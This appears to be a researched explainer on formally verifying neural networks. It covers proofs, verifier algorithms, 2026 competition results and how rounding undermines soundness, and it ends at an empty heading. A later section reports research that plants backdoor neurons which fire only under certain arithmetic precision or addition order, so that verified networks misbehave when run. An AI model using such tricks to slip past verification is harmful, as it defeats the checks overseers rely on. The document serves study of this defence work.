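# Formal verification and neural networks that learn: what can be proved and which assumptions training breaks

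## What do verification and training each take for granted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must do. The proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested. Computer scientists developed the basic methods in the late 1960s and the 1970s for programs that people write line by line.

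The designers of a neural network choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training then changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down how the finished network should get from input to output. Researchers have nevertheless applied formal proof to neural networks, often to aircraft controllers and image classifiers.

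Someone who proves a theorem about a program assumes that the program will not change and that the mathematical description matches the machine. Training relies on a different assumption, that a network with a small error on its training examples will also behave well on other inputs.

### Proof and testing

Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case for proof in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users didn't know in advance which ones, so they needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but "never ... their absence", and that a convincing demonstration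 of correctness requires looking at the structure inside the mechanism.

Leslie Lamport defines a formal proof as one that shows a program meets its specification in enough detail, and in a precise enough logical system, for a computer to check it. His *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) extended correctness proofs to programs with several processes running at once. The specification often has a precondition, which describes the inputs or starting states that the proof covers, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable results.

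One of Dijkstra's examples, with the variables renamed, illustrates how such a proof works. The program finds the remainder when n is divided by d, using only doubling, halving and subtraction. It starts with r = n and s = d and doubles s until s exceeds r. It then halves s repeatedly until s is back to d, and after each halving it subtracts s from r if s is no larger than r. For n = 17 and d = 5, s rises to 20, then falls to 10 (r becomes 7) and to 5 (r becomes 2), so the remainder is 2.

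That run tests one pair of numbers. The proof for all pairs (n at least 0, d above 0) uses the condition 0 ≤ r < s. It holds when the halving begins, because the doubling stopped only once s exceeded r. Suppose it holds before some pass through the loop. Halving s gives 0 ≤ r < 2s. If s ≤ r, the program subtracts s from r, which leaves r below s. Otherwise r is already below s. The condition therefore holds after every pass. The loop ends with s = d, so 0 ≤ r < d. Since the program subtracts only multiples of d, r is the remainder.

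An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The argument from one step to all steps is mathematical induction. The proof has to state where the condition holds, since it may fail between the halving and the subtraction. Lamport (2024) adds in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that, for an inductive invariant, a step from any state that satisfies the condition must lead to another such state, even if the program could never reach the first one. The argument therefore depends only on what a single step can do, not on the history of the run.

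### Safety and liveness

The remainder program also has to finish. A program that loops forever never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Lamport therefore divided correctness into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the program stopping with a wrong result. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program stopping.

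The exact version comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions. A program that stops repeats its last state forever. Here σᵢ denotes the first i states of an execution σ.

- P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation at all is still outside P.
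- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole execution in P.

A finite record of a run can show that a safety property was violated, but not that a liveness property was, because the required event might still happen later.

Their main theorem states that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The executions that violate a property P fall into two groups. In the first, the execution reaches a point after finitely many steps from which no continuation can satisfy P. Ruling out exactly these executions is a safety property. In the second, every finite prefix can be continued to satisfy P, but the full execution still violates it. Ruling out exactly these is a liveness property, because every finite sequence still has an allowed continuation. If the sequence can be continued to satisfy P, that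 continuation is allowed; otherwise, all its continuations belong to the first group, which the liveness property doesn't rule out. An execution that satisfies both properties is in neither group, so it satisfies P.

Safety and liveness require different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a quantity that shrinks with every step and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of halvings left in the remainder program.

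Most specifications for trained networks are simple safety properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form, which is that if the input x lies in a set D_in, the output f(x) lies in a set D_out. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft. Its engineers required that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The set of such situations is infinite, so testing can find violations but cannot show that there are none, which is the limit Dijkstra described. Induction is of little use here because a typical network of this kind computes its output in one pass without a loop, but it becomes relevant again for training, which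 is a loop.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and looks for either a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound.

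Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe a tradeoff between speed and precision. Complete methods encode the network exactly and search for a violation, which becomes very slow on large networks. Incomplete methods replace the network with a coarser description that is easier to bound, but they raise false alarms. Better engineering cannot remove the tradeoff altogether. No algorithm can decide every property of every program, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that even for a standard class of networks, verification is decidable but NP-complete. As far as anyone knows, the worst-case time therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network.

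Soundness is a theorem about an algorithm, but the tool people run is software with bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on a shared set of problems. Eight had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, with counts ranging from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, an unfinished early version. These counts overstate unsoundness because they include missing counterexamples, which are less serious than false claims of proof. They may also leave out some false claims of proof, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance and such a claim goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a valid counterexample.

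### A network small enough to check by hand

Networks combine weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two ReLUs and two adjustable parameters, a and b:

f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x), for x in [−1, 1].

Suppose a = b = 1 and we require f(x) to be at most 1.5 for every allowed x. The proof has two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero, so f(x) = ax, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first term is zero, so f(x) = −bx, which is also at most 1. The requirement therefore holds with 0.5 to spare. For other values of a and b, the same two cases show that it holds exactly when neither exceeds 1.5.

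Now train the network on one example, the input x = 1 with target output 3. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target; take ½(f(x) − 3)². The gradient of the loss lists its derivative with respect to each parameter. A gradient step multiplies each derivative by a chosen step size and subtracts the result from the parameter, which lowers the loss if the step is small enough. At x = 1 the output is simply a, so:

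- the loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2;
- its derivative with respect to a is (1 − 3)·1 = −2, and with respect to b it is 0, because the second ReLU outputs zero;
- with step size 0.4, a becomes 1 − 0.4·(−2) = 1.8, and b stays at 1.

The loss falls from 2 to 0.72, so the step succeeded as training, but f(1) is now 1.8, which violates the requirement. A smaller step size only delays the violation. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.4, a moves to 1.2, then 1.38, then 1.542, crossing the limit on the third step.

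Training can break the requirement even when the example is consistent with it. The target of 3 contradicts the requirement outright, so that violation could fairly be blamed on whoever supplied the example. Suppose instead that the example is x = 0.5 with target 1, which is well within the limit. The loss is smallest at a = 2, and with step size 0.4 the parameter rises from 1 to 1.1 to 1.19 and so on, passing 1.5 on the seventh step. The requirement is then violated at x = 1, where there is no training data.

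In both cases the step is calculated from the loss alone. Let g be any other smooth quantity that depends on the parameters. A small gradient step with step size η changes g by roughly −η times the inner product of the gradients of the loss and g, which can have either sign. A target of 0.5 at x = 1 would have lowered a and so helped to meet the requirement, but only by luck. Similarly, Singh and colleagues argue that full-sized networks often violate safety specifications because standard training does not include those specifications in its objective. Additional ordinary data may help without ensuring that a network meets its specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a network cannot learn robustness (small changes in input cause only small changes in output) from data alone, since the requirement covers inputs outside the data set.

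Training can also be described as a program, a loop whose state is the pair (a, b). The requirement holds in the initial state, but a training step can break it, so it is not a loop invariant. "The requirement holds after every step" is a safety property of the training run, and "the loss eventually falls below 0.01" is a liveness property. When the target is 3, no run can satisfy both, because a loss that low requires a to be above 2.85.

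### Five assumptions under strain

A guarantee about a network that came from training, or that is still in training, depends on some or all of the following.

1. The arithmetic is exact. Dijkstra proved the remainder program correct under what he called "perfect arithmetic", and his advice to doubters was to state which properties the machine's operations must have (for that program, exact integers from 0 to 2n). Many network verifiers implicitly assume real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues note, while the networks run on rounded ones. Ordinary training does nothing to keep outputs clear of the limit in a requirement, so a rounding error can decide on which side an output falls.

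2. The specification expresses what its writers want. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models turn informal problems into formal specifications, includes a case where the problem called for pairs of numbers with no common factor. The model GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that merely excluded pairs of even numbers, so (3, 6) would pass, and a wrong program could have earned a valid proof. People resort to training largely for tasks where they have examples and no rule, which leaves them able to write down only part of what they want.

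3. The inputs stay in the assumed set. The proof for the small network covers x up to 1; at x = 2 the original network outputs 2. For most tasks, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs that a network will meet, and specifications commonly settle for small regions around the training examples. Training fits a network to a sample, and a later difference between that sample and the inputs in use (a distribution shift) can take the network where neither the examples nor the proof reach.

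4. The parameters are fixed. Verification is a one-time cost that need not recur "unless the model changes", in the words of Dolcetti and colleagues. Training consists of changing the model, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, warn that even benign updates can make a network lose abilities it had or drift from the behaviour its developers intended.

5. Each change preserves the invariant. If the parameters must move, induction offers a substitute for fixed ones: prove that no permitted update can break the requirement, and the guarantee carries over from each version of the network to the next. An ordinary gradient step comes with no such proof, because its direction and length depend on the loss and the step size, and in the small network one step was enough to take a from 1 to 1.8.

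## What can be proved about a trained network that no longer changes?

Once training ends and nobody alters the parameters, the network is a fixed function. Proving something about such a frozen network means bounding its outputs over a whole set of inputs. The leading verifiers do this by combining cheap bounds with case splitting, and the small network from the previous section is enough to show how. With a = b = 1 it is

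f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x in [−1, 1],

and the requirement is f(x) ≤ 1.5. The true maximum is 1, at either end of the interval.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, while ignoring how neurons depend on one another.

- Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x.
- A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints is enough. Both max(0, x) and max(0, −x) lie in [0, 1].
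- The output is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 + 0 and 1 + 1.

(If a neuron's weight is negative, the upper bound on the sum uses that neuron's lower bound.) The result is f(x) ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove 1.5, so a verifier with no other method would have to return "unknown". An output of 2 would require both ReLUs to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. In a deep network, such impossible combinations tend to accumulate from layer to layer. The method is popular anyway because it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

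### Linear relaxation

A better bound keeps track of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) is flat and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends. That line is (x + 1)/2. Replacing x by −x gives the line for the other ReLU:

- max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 because x cancels, so f(x) ≤ 1. This proves the requirement, and 1 is also the exact maximum of f.

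Suppose earlier bounds show that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Then max(0, z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Together, these bounds enclose a triangle, which is a convex relaxation of the ReLU's exact graph. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and can be represented exactly.

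The relaxation was exact for f, but often it isn't. Take a tent-shaped network,

T(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½), for x in [−1, 1],

which is 0 for negative x, rises to ½ at x = ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the requirement is T(x) ≤ 0.6. The second ReLU has a negative weight, so an upper bound on T needs a line below that ReLU, and

T(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½).

The right-hand side equals 1 − α at x = 1 and 3α at x = −1. The best choice is α = ¼, which makes both 0.75, so no slope can prove a bound of 0.6. Searching for good slopes is still worthwhile, because α = 0 would give a bound of only 1. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, searches by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

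### Branch and bound

The remaining option is to split the problem into cases and bound each one. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x, so T(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − ½), and setting α = ½ makes the right-hand side equal to ½. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero, so T(x) = 0. T(x) is below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof.

With the same split, plain intervals are enough for the original network too. They give f(x) ≤ 1 on each half, as in the two-case proof by hand.

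A verifier automates this process. It computes a bound for each case and closes the case if the bound proves the requirement. Otherwise it searches for an input that violates the requirement, and if it finds none, it splits the case again. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a particular ReLU is on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear within that case, and linear programming finds the exact maximum. Splitting on ReLUs therefore always ends, which makes the method complete, but k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

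Some verifiers hand the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming, for example, gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and describes its output h by linear conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if δ = 0, they force h = 0. Allowing δ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle of the linear relaxation again, so the problem is hard only because δ must be either 0 or 1.

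The competition results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a minimal baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties. α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library for linear bounds, proved 1,982. Some of that difference comes from other refinements in α,β-CROWN and from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The counterexample counts were much closer, at 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. A simple search can often find a violation, but proving that none exists usually requires checking many cases.

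### Hard, but decidable

Singh and colleagues credit the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violating input exists. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as any other question in NP.

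A list of which ReLUs are on and which are off can certify that a violating input exists. Given the list, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities, which linear programming can check in polynomial time. Using the input itself as the certificate is a problem because real numbers can have endless digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing real values doesn't work without a bound on the size of their representation. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function and proves a polynomial bound that an earlier argument had left out.

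To show that the question is also as hard as anything in NP, one can translate a known hard problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Build one such neuron for each clause and let the first output be y₁ = 1 minus their sum. Then y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

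This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but the network also accepts values in between. The tent function T rules those out because on [0, 1] it is zero only at the two ends. The second output y₂ is the sum of T(xᵢ) over all variables, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. Some input in the allowed range then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one. The construction needs only one hidden layer, and the 2021 paper likewise proves that the problem stays NP-hard when restricted to one layer and simple specifications.

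Verification is hard in the worst case, but not every instance is hard. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built in much this way from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

It is decidable whether a ReLU network with a fixed number of neurons meets a linear specification. Such a network always stops and consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier can in principle check them all. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. This doesn't rule out verifying ReLU networks, because the theorem concerns programs in general, including those that may loop forever.

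The undecidability of program verification carries over only to classes of networks that can imitate every program, such as recurrent networks with unlimited running time and exact arithmetic. Ordinary feedforward ReLU networks cannot do this. Singh and colleagues argue that network verification is undecidable in general because a network can be written as a program, but this doesn't follow, since many easily analysed things can also be written as programs.

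### The ACAS Xu networks

Interest in proofs about neural networks dates from the early 2000s and came largely from aviation, according to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018). The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu and reported that the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

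The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network has five inputs, which describe the situation of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest output. Engineers wrote ten properties. Verifiers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 problems.

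With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three verifiers solved all 186. Bounds let verifiers handle nearly all the patterns without examining each one. Having only five inputs also helps, because splitting the input ranges quickly produces small regions.

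In the field's best-known safety benchmark, the properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. About a quarter of the problems therefore have a counterexample, so attempting a proof is also a good way to find faults.

### What the 2026 competition could and couldn't solve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Entrants' tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and the most popular machine has a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

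The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

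Almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances. Without safeNLP, its share falls from 94 to 91 percent. The table gives its results on eight benchmarks, using the counts that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
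|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Challenging Certified Training (images) | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
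| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the track, VGGNet16, has no unsolved instances, while the worst results come from two vision transformers (ViTs) that are almost two thousand times smaller. Difficulty also depends heavily on the set of inputs and the kind of computation. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind large language models, use several non-linear operations that cannot be handled by drawing a triangle around a ReLU. The two in the benchmark have only two or three layers, and they classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is that the class stays the same when every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Even with changes this small, α,β-CROWN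 left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved within the limit of 100 seconds.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of it. Its proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so a verifier that always answered "proved" would look almost perfect. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

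Filtering affects the other rows too. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic linear relaxation could verify, which makes the unsolved share larger than it would be on a random sample. The CORA benchmark deliberately sets short time limits. In Challenging Certified Training, 18 of the 60 instances were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to finish them in 1,000 seconds. The benchmark's six networks were trained in a way that made them easier to verify. On their unfiltered test problems, with the same time limit, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 undecided, or 5 percent, although the rate reached 14 percent for one network.

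Totals from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, but over 16 benchmarks rather than 24. Many benchmarks with the same name in both years also contain different instances. In safeNLP, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances both times, but 433 properties held in 2025 and 418 in 2026. The ACAS Xu results do match, with 139 properties holding and 47 failing in each year. However, three verifiers solved all of ACAS Xu in 2025 as well, so it can no longer show whether the best tools are improving.

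### Probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees described so far are deterministic, meaning that a proved property has no exceptions if the verifier is sound and its assumptions hold. Some other methods allow a small probability of error so that they can handle larger networks. The meaning of that probability depends on the method.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network. To classify an input x, the new classifier adds random noise to x many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. For example, suppose a one-dimensional network answers "low" below 1 and "high" above it, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At x = 0, the network answers "low" on a noisy copy with probability 0.84. Moving x to the right lowers that probability, which reaches one half at x = 1, so the smoothed answer stays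 the same for any shift smaller than 1.

The useful theorem is that this example is the worst case. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the most common answer at x has probability p above one half, then no shift of x shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a shift is ordinary Euclidean distance. Nothing in the formula depends on the network's structure, so the method needs only the ability to run the network.

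The guarantee has a probability of error because p is estimated from random samples. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer. Then with 99.9 percent confidence p is at least 0.993 (the thousandth root of 0.001), and R is about 2.46σ. The guarantee covers every shift within that radius, including one chosen by an attacker, but there is up to a 0.1 percent chance that unlucky sampling made the radius too large. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each answer and may be less accurate than the original because of the noise.

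Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about typical inputs. If someone draws n inputs at random and records the largest output, the chance that the next random input produces a larger one is at most 1/(n + 1). The verifier NNV includes a method based on this idea, which scales to larger networks and input sets than its exact methods. The guarantee allows exceptions. When one training step raised a to 1.8 in the small network, the requirement failed for x above 0.83, a twelfth of the interval. Twenty random inputs would all miss that region about 18 percent of the time. In an image classifier, the violating region can be so small that random sampling would practically never hit it, but an attacker who searches for it might still find it.

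### Claims a verifier can support

How much a deterministic proof about a frozen network is worth depends largely on the set of inputs it covers.

For image classifiers, the usual claim is local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Developers can repeat the proof for each image in a test set and report the share that passes, but each proof covers only inputs near its own image. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than inputs near one example. Singh and colleagues call such properties global and note that they are hard to write for images and text, where a single input number has no clear meaning.

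A verifier can also compare two runs of the same network. For example, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result should never give a smaller estimate for a larger input, and the competition's NN4Sys benchmark includes such specifications. In a new monotonicity benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

The most ambitious claims concern networks that control machines. Invariants become useful again here because the controller acts repeatedly, and researchers try to find a region of safe states that no step leaves. To prove this, they combine the controller and a model of the machine into one large network and verify a single step. The competition's cersyve benchmark requires this kind of proof for nine control tasks. A related benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a verifier can determine if a controller keeps a small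 quadrotor drone stable. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 instances and refuted the other 12. LSNC-ReLU represents the drone as a small neural network trained to approximate the physics of flight in two dimensions, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

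## Does the proof still hold for the program that runs?

Most of the verifiers described so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the program that runs rounds the result of most operations to a fixed number of bits. The difference between the exact and computed results is usually tiny, but someone who knows how the machine rounds can make it large on purpose.

### Rounding and the order of addition

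Machine-learning software normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have room for about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10⁸ the available numbers are 8 apart. The computer can therefore store 10⁸ exactly, but it rounds 10⁸ + 1 back to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Over the real numbers both expressions equal 1. With 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, the computer also gets 1 both times.

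Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, which may number in the thousands. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive a network, doesn't fix the order of these additions. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many network inputs the machine processes at once. On parallel processors, it can change from one run to the next.

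The small network from the earlier sections is enough to show how this can undermine a proof. Give it an extra neuron whose three inputs are fixed at 1 and whose weights are 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸. Let s be that neuron's output, and define

g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 1 − s, for x in [−1, 1].

Over the real numbers, s = 1, so g is the same function as f and never exceeds 1.5. A 32-bit machine that adds the weights from left to right gets s = 0. On that machine, g(x) = f(x) + 1, which reaches 2 at x = 1, so the program violates the requirement even though the proof contains no mistake.

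### Verified networks that failed when run

Cordeiro and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Jia and Rinard (2020), who proposed an algorithm that takes a property proved for the real-valued network and searches for an input on which the floating-point network violates it. Zombori and colleagues (2021) targeted the verifier's own arithmetic by building networks with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular condition switches on. Some verifiers missed the backdoor because of numerical errors in their optimisation software. Verifiers that rely only on careful bound propagation don't have this weakness.

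In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked those verifiers too. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's real-valued output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds every output the network can produce on the machine where it runs. They claim that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

To test this, they took a network that classifies handwritten digits, which other researchers had trained to withstand small changes to the image. They made five versions, each with a detector neuron much like s that makes the network give wrong answers when it fires. Two versions detect the precision of the arithmetic (32 or 64 bits), and three detect the order of addition. Each version classifies 98.11 percent of the test images correctly when its detector does not fire and 0.11 percent when it does.

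The precision detectors fired as designed. The researchers then ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and batch size. The first network failed in five. On one graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11 percent when images arrived one at a time and 98.11 percent in batches of ten. The second network failed in one environment. The third did not fail in any, because very few orders of addition trigger it.

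Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks with 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images. All ten passed on the first order-sensitive network and four passed on the second, but none passed on the third or on the precision-sensitive network.

The failures on the third network involve a machine nobody has observed. Szász and colleagues reply that listing the possible orders of operations in a complex environment is very hard, so a verifier should account for all of them. The precision result is harder to dismiss, because nine of the ten configurations computed in 64 bits, while networks usually run in 32.

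These are deliberate attacks, so they matter most to a customer who receives both a network and its proof from a supplier they don't fully trust. In a network without a backdoor, rounding should matter mainly when an output is already close to the limit, but it can still cause errors. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who created misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

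### Export and quantization

The verified network may differ from the one that runs, even if the arithmetic is exact. Developers usually train a network in one framework and convert it to ONNX for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence and doesn't define it mathematically. The software that later runs the network may also merge layers or choose between several convolution algorithms.

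*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists further ways the verified network can differ from the program that runs. Some export tools record the operations from a single run, so they can miss branches that run didn't take. If the exported network pads its images differently from the original, a verifier may produce a valid proof about the wrong computation.

In quantization, developers deliberately replace the network's floating-point numbers with small integers, usually 8-bit, to save memory and time. Each integer stands for a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the small network has a = b = 1.45, which satisfies the limit of 1.5, and the step is 0.4. The nearest multiple to 1.45 is 1.6, so the quantized network outputs 1.6 at x = 1 and violates the requirement. Real quantization generally uses much finer steps, but it also changes far more numbers.

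A proof about the original network also covers the quantized network if quantization provably changes the output by less than the margin in that proof. Without such a bound, the quantized network needs its own proof. Integer arithmetic makes that proof easier in one respect, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available range. However, verifiers built for real numbers can't generally be reused, so researchers translate the quantized network into constraints on individual bits or into an integer program. For some networks with one-bit weights, they can use a solver for logical formulas.

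### When two verifiers disagree

The organisers of the annual verification competition must decide which tool is right when one reports a proof and another a counterexample. Until 2026, they allowed a counterexample to violate the conditions in the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property that holds as written can fail once the conditions are relaxed.

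For example, if f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1] but f(1.0001) is above 1, an input tolerance of 0.0001 would make x = 1.0001 an acceptable counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another submitted this counterexample, and the organisers would have to count both answers as correct.

In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of the ONNX software, and then treated the output in one of three ways:

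- If it violated the property outright, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points.
- If it came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not be used against a claim of proof.
- Otherwise the counterexample was incorrect.

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points in a borderline case, though the organisers no longer treat the doubtful one as a refutation. The reference run is also subject to rounding, so a different machine could classify some of these cases differently.

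The competition counts a missing counterexample as an error, and most errors come from a few benchmarks. The last column below gives the source of most or all of each tool's errors.

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
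| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid.

SobolBox has only two recorded errors, but its developer describes its claims of proof as unsound. It searches for violations by sampling, and when it finds none, it may report that the property holds. The competition credited it with proving 204 properties, and although those answers may all be right, sampling did not prove any of them.

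### Hidden counterexamples

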